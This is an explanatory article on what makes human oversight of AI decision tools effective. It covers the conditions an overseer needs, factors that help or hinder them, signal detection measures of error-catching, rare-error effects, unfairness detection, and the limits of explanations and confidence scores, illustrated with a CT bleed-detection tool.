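# What Makes Human Oversight of AI Effective: System Design, Overseers and Working Conditions

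## What human oversight is and when it is effective

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the supervision of an AI system by one or more people who can influence what the system does, or what follows from its output, in order to reduce risk. Hospitals, lenders, employers and public agencies use AI systems to help make decisions about diagnoses, loans, jobs and benefits, and in many of these settings a law or company policy makes a person responsible for catching the system's errors. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, though critics such as Ben Green doubt that people can do what such rules require. In some studies people caught the errors of automated systems, but in others they followed wrong outputs or overrode correct ones.

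The definition above follows *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). The overseer, the person assigned to the task, can step in while the system runs, reverse a faulty decision afterwards or adjust the system's settings. A successor framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that oversight is deliberate, so an organisation has to name the overseer, train them and give the role a place in its structure. The overseer monitors the system and intervenes on finding a risk.

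*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, warns that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself improve the outcome. One of its cases is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently went along with the tool. An accurate tool deserves agreement most of the time, so frequent agreement alone does not show whether the officers weighed each score or just copied it.

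### A tool that looks for bleeding in the head

Gaube and colleagues illustrate their framework with a radiologist in an emergency department who uses AI to help read head scans. The scans come from computed tomography (CT), which builds cross-sectional images from X-rays. The most urgent finding is a haemorrhage, a bleed inside the skull that can kill within hours. The AI tool flags suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. The radiologist looks at the images, accepts or rejects the flags, and writes the report.

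Hospitals already work this way. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* (Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a tool used at the university hospital of Poitiers in France. When the tool detects something, it adds a marked-up series of images and a short report to the patient's file. Otherwise, it adds a report reading "no findings". On 682 scans of patients with head injuries, 98 of which showed a bleed, the tool found 87 bleeds and missed 11. It also raised 46 false alarms, so about one flag in three was wrong. Calcium deposits caused 16 of these, and others came from tumours, normal veins and scanner artefacts.

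A Swedish comparison gives a better idea of what a radiologist could add to an AI tool. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three tools on 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm hospital, of which 176 showed a bleed. The best tool, made by Aidoc, missed 17 bleeds and raised 39 false alarms. The on-call radiologists, usually trainees, had read the same scans without AI and missed 24 bleeds. They had reported ten of the 17 bleeds that the tool missed, and the tool flagged 17 of the 24 that they missed, leaving only seven that both missed.

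Together, radiologist and tool could have brought the misses down to seven. That figure rests on the generous assumption, which Järlevi and colleagues state openly, that the radiologist accepts every correct flag and dismisses every false one. No radiologist in the study worked with the tools. Seven is therefore the fewest misses oversight could have achieved here, and its real effect depends on how close a radiologist comes to that. The researchers also counted a scan as clear if both radiologists who read it and all three tools had found nothing, so a bleed that all five missed was not counted.

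### Taking part and supervising

People often call the radiologist in this example a "human in the loop", but the phrase covers very different jobs, from labelling training data to vetoing a hiring recommendation. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose sorting these jobs by the person's causal role in the process. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without them. A person is on the loop if the process finishes by default but they can prevent, change or override the result.

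Two adjacent levels on an older scale of automation are easy to confuse. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level six, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. If the human is away, the computer therefore acts at level six but not at level five.

Baum and Laux treat oversight as an on-the-loop role. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system consciously and to intervene where this substantially reduces the risks the AI creates. A clerk who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without looking, is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. Someone who watches attentively and rightly leaves a good output alone is overseeing it, even though they changed nothing, because they would have stopped a bad one.

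The radiologist holds both positions. No diagnosis leaves the department without her signature, which makes her a gate. She is also responsible for noticing when the tool goes wrong, and if the hospital lets the tool move flagged scans to the top of the queue on its own, she supervises that ordering from outside, because it stands unless she changes it. Gaube and colleagues also treat user and overseer as two roles that one person can fill. Reading every scan keeps the radiologist engaged and familiar with the cases, but she may lose the critical distance that a supervisor needs. Where a hospital cannot afford a separate overseer, Baum and Laux suggest placing an independent reviewer at a higher level of the organisation (Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time, systemic and compliance layers), or designing the system to show where the radiologist disagrees with an independent benchmark.

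Reserving the word "oversight" for people on the loop is a proposal about terms, which Sterz and colleagues' definition does not require. It is useful because it prevents a mandatory signature from being treated as evidence of supervision. The two roles already appear side by side in newer work such as *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026). Both fit best where a system has recognisable moments of decision. An AI agent carries out a task in many small steps and may have no such moments. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that overseers of these systems must also set rules before the agent acts.

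### The four conditions

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be mainly reducing risk, and they define an overseer as effective if and only if four conditions hold. The overseer must have causal power, which means that some action available to them would avert the harm. They must have epistemic access, which means they know about the threat and which action would avert it. They also need the self-control to decide on that action and carry it out, and fitting intentions, which means they want to do so. The radiologist would fail in a different way depending on which condition was missing.

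Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Suppose the hospital's software sends the tool's "no findings" straight to the emergency doctors, who discharge the patient because of it, while the radiologist's correction goes into a field that nobody opens until morning. Although she has seen the bleed, is alert and wants the patient treated, her correction is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, an action that only seems to influence the outcome, like a stop button that is not connected to anything. How much power is enough varies. A factory robot may need a stop button or manual controls, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report the problem to the supplier.

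The EDPS describes a case from Poland, where job centres used a profiling algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had the formal right to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers also lacked time, training and clear guidelines, so the case does not isolate the effect of the managers' pressure.

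Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Suppose the radiologist's corrections now take effect at once, but her screen shows only the tool's verdict and its probability score, because the images have not loaded and the doctors downstairs are waiting. She can overrule the tool but has no grounds for doing so. She needs only enough knowledge to reach her goal, which does not have to include understanding the neural network inside the tool. Knowing that calcium deposits cause a good share of false alarms, as they did in Poitiers, may help her more than learning how the software works.

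Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available courses of action and follow through. It includes staying attentive, which is hard when little happens, as in Stockholm, where more than 95 percent of the scans showed no bleed. Severe lack of sleep, drugs or a seizure can also remove self-control. For example, the radiologist might spot a bleed that the tool missed, resolve to correct the draft report, and still sign it unchanged because she is exhausted at the end of a night shift. She would have the power, knowledge and will to correct it, and lack only self-control. In practice, tiredness would probably have kept her from noticing the bleed at all, and Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that self-control often comes before the other abilities. They also count a person as self-controlled if she hits a stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot injures a worker.

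An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce risk and gives due weight to everyone else's interests. A radiologist whose pay depends on the number of reports she finishes may see a doubtful shadow, know that it deserves a second look, and sign off on "no findings" anyway. Giving due weight to others' interests matters as much as wanting to reduce risk, because a radiologist who called every smudge a haemorrhage to be safe would miss no bleeds but would send healthy people to needless treatment. The extreme case is an overseer with bad intentions, and Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist overseer who uses an admissions system's override to push down applicants of colour.

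More ordinary pressures can also weaken oversight. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the incomes welfare recipients had declared and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, they had the power and understanding in theory to override them, but management targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many employees passed the notices on without proper review.

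### Responsibility, intentions and competence

Causal power, knowledge and control over one's own actions are also conditions that many philosophers set for moral responsibility. Sterz and colleagues adopt a definition under which a person is responsible for some aspect of the world if they can bring about a sufficient causal connection to it, know enough about their situation, and can decide on a course of action and carry it out. They therefore summarize their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions".

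The formula also helps show who is to blame when oversight fails. The radiologist whose corrections nobody reads is not effective, but she is not responsible for the missed bleed, and a hospital that blames her is using her as a scapegoat. The radiologist who signs carelessly to earn more is responsible, since she lacks only the right intentions. Several people can also be responsible at once. If the hospital's managers knew about the unread field and could have fixed it, they share the responsibility or bear it alone. This responsibility is moral, not legal. Legal definitions differ from one area of law to another, and Sterz and colleagues warn against reading their own definition as a blueprint.

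An experiment suggests that people feel roughly what the formula predicts. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, including Sterz, 2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. In each, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI assistant greyed out unsafe options, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. In the final round, every action led to a crash. Participants with one selectable action felt less morally responsible than those in the other groups. They also felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six options. Participants with one option could still reject it, but doing so could not resolve the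 situation, and participants across all groups rejected all the options in fewer than 2% of decisions.

The study measured feelings of responsibility, which may differ from responsibility itself, and its participants were not trained overseers. One of its results also seems to conflict with the framework. In the first nine rounds, where a safe outcome was possible, the group with only one option had the least causal power but made the most accurate decisions, which meant fewer crashes. The framework can explain this result. The assistant in this experiment never removed the right action, so the software reduced the risk and the person provided no real oversight. But Faas and colleagues ask whether anyone should require human oversight where a safer design leaves the human without a meaningful choice. The case for leaving people a real choice is much stronger when the assistant sometimes greys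 out the right action.

Sterz and colleagues do not add competence as a fifth condition, because a competent person is, roughly, one who knows what to do and is able to do it, and their conditions already cover both. Competence makes an overseer more likely to gain and keep epistemic access and self-control, and to use causal power well. But a competent person can still lack one of the conditions. In the CT example, even an excellent radiologist cannot oversee the tool while her screen is blank.

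### Three groups of factors

The conditions describe what must be true of the overseer, but not what a hospital should buy, whom it should hire or how it should plan shifts. For those decisions, Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors in three groups: the technical design of the system, the individual overseer, and the overseer's work environment. They also identify which conditions each factor usually supports (a plus sign in the table) or undermines (a minus sign).

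| Group | Factor | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Technical design | Intervention options | + | | | |
| Technical design | System adaptability | + | + | | |
| Technical design | System understandability | | + | | |
| Technical design | Interpretability of inputs and outputs | | + | | |
| Technical design | Preselection of outputs to review | | + | | |
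| Individual | Training | + | + | + | + |
| Individual | Domain expertise | + | + | | |
| Individual | Conscientiousness | | + | + | + |
| Individual | Exhaustion | | − | − | − |
| Individual | Motivation | | + | + | + |
| Individual | Automation bias | | − | − | − |
| Environment | Adequate job design | | + | + | + |
| Environment | Role conflicts | | | | − |
| Environment | Independent thinking | | + | | |
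| Environment | Accountability | | + | + | +/− |
| Environment | Time pressure | − | − | | |

Time pressure harms epistemic access because a radiologist who has only seconds to look at a scan sees less. It also harms causal power when the overseer has too little time to act, as when an override button stays active for only a split second. Independent thinking supports epistemic access because seeing the AI's output first can anchor the overseer's judgment. A radiologist who has just read "high probability of haemorrhage" tends to notice what fits that verdict. Accountability, here the duty to explain one's conduct, has both a plus and a minus sign in the table under fitting intentions. It can make the radiologist more careful, but it can also discourage her from overruling the tool if she has to file a report only when she does so.

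Automation bias is the habit of relying on a system's output instead of searching for information oneself, and it grows with the system's reliability. When a tool is nearly always right, it is reasonable to pay attention to other things, so the radiologist checks less and knows less as a result. If nothing bad happens for months, carelessness becomes routine. Sterz and colleagues say this last stage can be seen as a loss of self-control or as a drift in intentions, and the table marks both.

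Epistemic access depends on 14 of the 16 factors and causal power on only five, while training is the only factor that affects all four conditions. The table lists no technical factors under self-control or fitting intentions, but it would be too strict to conclude that better software cannot keep an overseer awake or well-meaning. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the same four conditions, acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with ill intentions, but argues that an interface that makes the work motivating and satisfying could make good intentions more likely.

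### How far the framework holds

The table is a set of reasoned guesses. Sterz and colleagues present it as a template for thinking, with examples that overlap and are not exhaustive. They say that the right cell sometimes depends on the setting and that parts of the mapping need considerable empirical research. They also give no reason for some of the marks. For instance, they explain how exhaustion weakens self-control and epistemic access, but not why it would worsen intentions. The plus and minus signs don't show how large each effect is, so a hospital that can afford either better training or shorter shifts can't use them to choose between the two.

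Others have adapted these conditions. The EDPS calls them necessary for effective oversight, but it replaces Sterz and colleagues' condition of self-control with a requirement that the operator have agency and be able to override the system. This nearly repeats causal power and no longer covers the tired radiologist. Gaube and colleagues keep the three groups, which they call human, technical and organisational factors, and rearrange the conditions around the two activities of oversight, monitoring and intervention. Monitoring requires that the right information is available and that the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention requires a capable overseer, which includes being willing, and an action that is feasible at that moment. They also judge effectiveness by whether the likelihood and severity of harm fall. A hospital can use the older definition to check, before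 the tool goes live, whether its radiologists are in a position to catch errors, but only by looking at results can it learn afterwards whether they did.

The most serious objection to the definitions is that they rest on the vague words "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues call the vagueness intentional and "an essential feature". They argue that effectiveness comes in degrees, and that calling an overseer effective without qualification means that the overseer is effective enough for their context. The same amount of power or knowledge may be enough in one context but not in another, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much any given context requires.

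EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) similarly asks for oversight that fits the context and is proportionate to the risk, with more formal and robust procedures where the danger to people's rights is high. This is a convincing argument against one universal threshold, since an overseer of a factory robot needs to act within a second, while an overseer of loan decisions needs some training in ethics. But organisations can easily interpret a standard that always depends on context in their own favour. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that without concrete, testable standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation can always explain in hindsight why its own was the best possible. Langer and Baum also helped formulate the four conditions,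 so they know the framework well.

Someone has to decide what figure counts as "enough", and in some settings existing practice provides one. At the Stockholm hospital, a second radiologist rereads every head scan within a few days, and eight of the 176 bleeds were still undetected after the second reading. A hospital that wanted to replace the second reader with an AI tool and one attentive radiologist could use that miss rate as the standard to match.

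## How overseers detect errors and how detection is measured

A miss rate alone does not show how well an overseer detects errors, because a radiologist who reports every smudge on a scan as a haemorrhage misses nothing. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) describes the overseer's task with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people decide whether a faint tone is present. In the paper, the signal is an error in the AI's output, and both inaccurate and unfair outputs count as errors.

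### Sensitivity and criterion

An overseer judges an output by the evidence that it is wrong, such as a shadow on a scan that the tool called clear. Wrong outputs usually come with more such evidence than correct ones, but the amounts overlap, because a harmless smudge can look alarming and a real bleed can be faint. The overseer therefore flags an output only when the evidence exceeds a cut-off. Flagging a wrong output is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. Flagging a correct output is a false alarm.

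The theory separates two properties of the overseer. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average evidence from wrong outputs and the average evidence from correct ones, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. An overseer with a positive c demands strong evidence before flagging, and one with a negative c flags readily. If the evidence from both kinds of output follows a normal curve with the same spread, then

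hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. Researchers run the formulas backwards to measure real people. With z as the inverse of Φ, d′ is z(hit rate) minus z(false alarm rate), and c is minus the average of the two z values.

In *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) compares two imaginary people who take a memory test in which half the faces are old and half are new. One recognises 84 percent of the old faces and mistakes 16 percent of the new ones for old. For the other, the figures are 98 and 50 percent. The first person gives 84 percent correct answers and the second only 74 percent, yet both have a d′ of about 2, so their memories are equally good. The second person says "old" more readily, with a c of about −1 instead of 0. If two radiologists checking a tool differed in this way, they would need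 to agree on how much evidence justifies a flag, because more training in reading scans would not address the difference.

AI advice can shift the criterion without changing accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a certain theme. Some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to decide that the theme was present. Knowledge of the task predicted sensitivity but not the criterion. Because participants were looking for themes in words, the results bear only indirectly on detecting AI errors.

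### Where the evidence comes from

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as gathering cues until the overseer has enough evidence to intervene. The cues have to be available, and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly.

Useful cues include a valid confidence estimate, an output that breaks a known rule of the field, a mismatch with an outside benchmark, or a sign that the case differs from the system's training data. The radiologist might need the patient's earlier scans, or a notice that the hospital has installed a scanner that wasn't represented in the tool's training data. Such cues help little if they arrive late or are spread across several programs. If no cue distinguishes wrong outputs from correct ones, d′ is zero, and even a perfectly attentive overseer can only flag outputs at random.

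Overseers can also miss an available cue because it is hard to find on the screen, it disappears too soon, or nobody taught them to look for it. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. Both the information they received beforehand and the design of the display during the task affected how well they caught errors.

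A pattern spread over many cases is especially easy to miss. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The AI's accuracy fell from 90 percent in the first ten recordings to 60, 50 and finally zero percent in the next three sets of ten. In the last ten, the sound and the picture came from different recordings. Only six of the 48 reported afterwards, unprompted, that the AI had got worse, and 18 did so when asked directly. The physicians were right 58 percent of the time in the last set, although anyone who had realised that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100 percent by reversing its answers.

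The physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96 percent led them to doubt themselves when they disagreed with it, which would be a failure of interpretation.

An experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers isolates this step better. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each teacher a student's exercise with five answers already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of five out of ten. In one version four answers were right, so the fair grade was eight. Teachers who believed a colleague had proposed the five gave grades that were on average 1.4 points away from the fair grade, and an AI label added an estimated 0.3 points to that gap in the researchers' regression. When the proposed grade was too generous, the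 label made no significant difference. The teachers had all the information they needed on one page, so the label changed only how much weight they gave that information.

Missing or unnoticed cues lower an overseer's sensitivity (d′). Interpretation can affect both d′ and the response criterion (c). For example, misreading a shadow lowers d′, while assuming that a strict machine is probably right raises c. Gaube and colleagues also place the perceived downsides of errors and interventions under interpretation, and these matter a great deal when errors are rare.

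### Twenty errors in a thousand outputs

The best tool in the Stockholm comparison was wrong on 56 of 3,902 scans, or 1.4 percent. Suppose a similar system produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and the overseer has a d′ of 2. With a criterion of zero, her hit rate is Φ(1), or 84 percent, and her false alarm rate is Φ(−1), or 16 percent. She catches about 17 of the 20 errors but also flags about 155 of the 980 correct outputs, so about nine in ten of her flags are mistaken.

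Whether she should be stricter depends on what each mistake costs. Measured from the midpoint, evidence of strength x is e^(d′x) times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. Before she looks, however, an output is 49 times as likely to be correct as wrong (980 divided by 20). If a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, flagging pays only when k × e^(d′x) exceeds 49. The best criterion is therefore

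c = ln(49/k) / d′

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, k is 1 and c is ln(49)/2, or about 1.95. The overseer now catches only three or four of the 20 errors and raises one or two false alarms. She makes about 18 mistakes, compared with 20 if nobody checked the system. No other cut-off would give her fewer mistakes, though she may look negligent.

The table gives the expected results for higher costs of a miss, each time with the best criterion and a d′ of 2.

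| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Best criterion | Errors caught, of 20 | Correct outputs flagged, of 980 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 69% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 11.6 | 35.6 | 25% |
| 49 | 0 | 16.8 | 155.5 | 10% |
| 100 | −0.36 | 18.3 | 254.8 | 7% |

For a haemorrhage, a ratio of 100 may well be too low. The ratio also depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag only sends the scan to a colleague for a second look, a false alarm wastes a few minutes, so the radiologist can flag freely. She needs to be much surer if her flag replaces the tool's result and starts treatment.

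Better sensitivity helps more than a lower threshold. With a d′ of 3 and misses and false alarms weighted equally, the overseer would catch 11.6 errors, as in the table's second row, but raise only 2.5 false alarms instead of 36. These illustrative numbers depend on the assumed normal curves, especially at high criteria, where the results depend on the curves' tails. Wixted notes that real data often depart from the assumption that the curves have equal spread. Researchers then often use the area under the curve that plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the criterion moves, because this measure doesn't require that assumption.

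### Why people miss rare targets

In visual search experiments, people look for a target among distracting objects, and they become stricter about reporting one when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early study by Wolfe and colleagues in which the share of missed targets rose from 7 to 30 percent when the researchers cut the share of displays with a target from 50 to 1 percent.

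*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Rare targets raised the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect, and did not reliably change sensitivity. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller, because small studies reported the most extreme results and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. Professional radiologists and security officers did not differ significantly from novices.

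A competing explanation is lost attention. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes missed rare targets mainly to mind wandering, based on a study in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 percent of displays. An overseer whose mind wanders needs a different job design from one who is attentive but demands too much evidence.

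Most attempts to help people find rare targets have had disappointing results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. Only one helped people find more rare targets. It used short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also raised false alarms, as a lower criterion for reporting a target would. Rewards can also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were distributed unequally than when they were distributed equally, although rarity still influenced them more than reward did.

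It is less clear how far these results apply to overseers who judge one output at a time. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they were right, and many overseers never get such feedback. They also describe classification experiments without feedback in which people did the opposite and broadened a category as its members became rarer. An overseer of loan decisions might therefore start objecting to trivial flaws once serious ones become rare. But searching a scan for a missed bleed is much more like the search experiments.

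If the effect carries over, overseers will miss a larger share of errors as AI systems improve, though not necessarily more errors. Suppose d′ is 2 and misses and false alarms are equally bad. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, an overseer using the best criterion misses 54 of them, or 54 percent. If only 20 are wrong, the overseer misses about 17, or 83 percent.

### Why unfairness is harder to detect

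A later scan can often settle whether a patient had a bleed, but an unfair output may look normal. Suppose a system approves loans for 60 percent of applicants from one group and 50 percent from another, although both groups are equally creditworthy. No single file reveals the difference. An overseer would need about 390 decisions from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it with an ordinary significance test at the 5 percent level. Gaube and colleagues accordingly assign group fairness to longer-term oversight, which uses data from days or weeks.

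Judging a single case is hard for other reasons, which *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) describes for discrimination by people. Observers often lack a comparison case. Someone who sees a civil servant being unfriendly to an immigrant may not know how the same official treats everyone else. The treatment may also have another explanation. A landlord who turns down a Muslim applicant may have done so because of religion, or because another applicant documented better finances. Unlike these observers, an overseer of an AI system may be able to rerun the same application with only the applicant's sex changed. But this test misses unfairness that enters through details correlated with sex, such as a career break.

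People also disagree about what fairness requires. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another would repay a loan, and a system approves exactly those people. An overseer who flags the gap in approval rates scores a hit if fairness means equal approval rates, but a false alarm if it means equal accuracy. Langer and colleagues therefore say that anyone who applies signal detection to unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness.

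Jakob and colleagues removed that dispute from their experiments by teaching participants a rule for who deserved a pay rise, based on three performance scores. Participants then reviewed a fictional panel's decisions and flagged those that might be biased. They were more suspicious when the panel had denied a rise than when it granted one, and when a case fitted common expectations about who suffers discrimination. Harm strongly affected how readily participants suspected bias, but only slightly affected how well they recognised it. Overseers with the same tendency would catch more unfair refusals than unfair favours, even where every favour takes a place from somebody else.

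### Three levels of success

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways oversight can succeed, each more demanding than the last. The first is handover, where the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. If the CT tool crashes, the radiologist reads the scans without it. The second is error detection, where the system keeps running and the overseer must find its bad outputs and decide whether to override them. The third is synergy, where the overseer corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone so reliably that person and AI together do better than either would alone. In Stockholm, synergy would have required fewer misses than the best tool's 17, without a large number of false alarms.

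Schlicker and colleagues offer two simpler tests: whether the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and whether they do at least as well as the person alone. The physicians in their study never passed both. When the AI was 90 percent accurate, the physicians using it reached only 81 percent, so their involvement made the results worse. Once the AI began to fail, their decisions were more accurate than the AI's but less accurate than the unaided judgments that half of them had made before seeing its advice. A hospital that applied only the first test would have judged the oversight a success while the AI was doing the most damage.

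### Accuracy when the AI is wrong and when it is right

Detection results are easier to interpret when human accuracy is reported separately for cases where the AI is wrong and cases where it is right. Human accuracy when the AI is wrong is the share of wrong outputs for which the person still reaches the right answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for its 416 raters. In a yes-or-no task, accuracy when the AI is wrong equals the hit rate, and accuracy when the AI is right equals one minus the false alarm rate. When more than two answers are possible, accuracy when the AI is wrong can be lower than the hit rate, because a person can spot an error and then choose another wrong answer.

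Overall accuracy mixes the two and can be higher for an overseer who catches no errors than for one who catches most of them. In the example with 20 errors, a clerk who accepts everything is right 98 percent of the time. The overseer with a criterion of zero catches 17 errors, but if each of her flags reverses the output, she is right only 84 percent of the time. She improves on the AI's accuracy only if she corrects more outputs than she spoils. Here, that requires a hit rate more than 49 times her false alarm rate, but at a criterion of zero it is only about five times as high.

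To measure both rates, an organisation needs the true answer for the outputs an overseer accepted as well as those she flagged. A hospital that reviews only overrides never counts the errors its overseers accepted. Rare errors also make the hit rate hard to estimate. An overseer who catches 17 of 20 errors could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 62 to 97 percent. A test set with many more errors would narrow that range. But the search experiments suggest that people lower their criterion when errors are common, so such a test would probably overstate the share of errors the same overseers catch in their daily work.

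### Comparisons with the better of human and AI

The broadest evidence on synergy between people and AI comes from two meta-analyses by the same team. The earlier one, from 2024, combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, mostly with non-generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports that the earlier one found people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

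The average combines gains and losses. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination of person and AI outperformed the better of the two by 0.46 standard deviations where the person was stronger, and fell short by 0.54 where the AI was stronger. This fits the fact that a strong AI makes few errors, so a person has few outputs to correct and many correct ones that they could make worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses occurred in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains, and that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

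The newer synthesis gives little support to the idea that people were learning to work with AI, which was one possible explanation for that last result. Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. The results also varied widely, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated pipeline.

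Most of these experiments asked people to do a task with an AI's help rather than supervise one. Their performance measures also may not reflect how much harm each mistake does. A hospital, for example, could reasonably accept lower average accuracy in exchange for fewer missed bleeds. In an exploratory analysis, combinations of a person and an AI came closer to synergy, or achieved it more often, when each handled different parts of the task. The pooled data cannot show whether dividing the work caused the improvement.

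## Explanations, confidence scores and the order of judgement

To correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, an overseer needs evidence to tell them apart. Designers often try to provide this evidence by adding information to the output, such as a heat map over a scan or a confidence percentage next to a diagnosis. Sterz and colleagues count such measures among the technical factors that support epistemic access. In several experiments, though, the extra information mainly made people accept more of the AI's answers, including wrong ones. Another remedy is to have the overseer judge the case before seeing the AI's answer.

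### What an overseer can see besides the output

Suppose the CT tool flags a bleed, and a heat map shows that one bright spot drove the result. The radiologist recognises the spot as a calcium deposit and rejects the flag. For this to work, the map has to show what really drove the output, and it has to look different when the tool is wrong. The radiologist also has to notice the difference, and reading the map has to take her less effort than checking the scan without it.

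Other kinds of information depend on similar steps, and each can fail in its own way.

| Information | How it could expose an error | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Features that drove the output | The tool flagged a bleed because of a calcium deposit | A wrong output can rest on a region that looks relevant |
| Confidence score | A low score marks a scan that deserves a closer look | Some errors come with a high score |
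| Similar past cases | The retrieved scans look unlike this patient's | The tool selects cases by the same features that misled it |
| Explanation in words | One step contradicts the scan or the patient's history | Fluent reasoning can support a wrong answer |
| Logs | The tool processed the wrong series of images | Reading the log takes longer than reading the scan |
| Known limits | The scan comes from a type of scanner that is new to the tool | The list is out of date or too general for this case |

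Explanations in words have become much more common with large language models, which can write a rationale for any answer they give. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that these explanations can fail to reflect how the model reached its decision, which makes them a poor way to check it.

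Even a correct explanation can mislead. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues had 85 healthcare practitioners read chest X-rays with an AI's help. When the AI was wrong, correct explanations led participants to agree with it. An explanation might accurately describe a shadow on the lung while the AI draws the wrong diagnosis from it. Explanations improved performance when their quality matched that of the answer, and reduced it when, for example, the AI was right but its explanation contained many inaccuracies. An explanation is therefore useful as evidence only if it gets visibly worse when the answer is wrong. A developer who makes every explanation more convincing could remove the difference that the overseer needs to tell right answers from wrong ones.

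### What a confidence score can and cannot show

A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches the share of outputs that are right, so that 90 percent of outputs scored at 90 percent are right. If only 70 percent of them are right, an overseer who trusts the score will check too few. But calibration alone does not help overseers find errors. The best tool in the Stockholm comparison was right on 98.6 percent of scans, so a label reading "98.6 percent" on every scan would be calibrated but would not show the radiologist which scans to recheck. To help find errors, the score also has to be lower for wrong outputs than for right ones.

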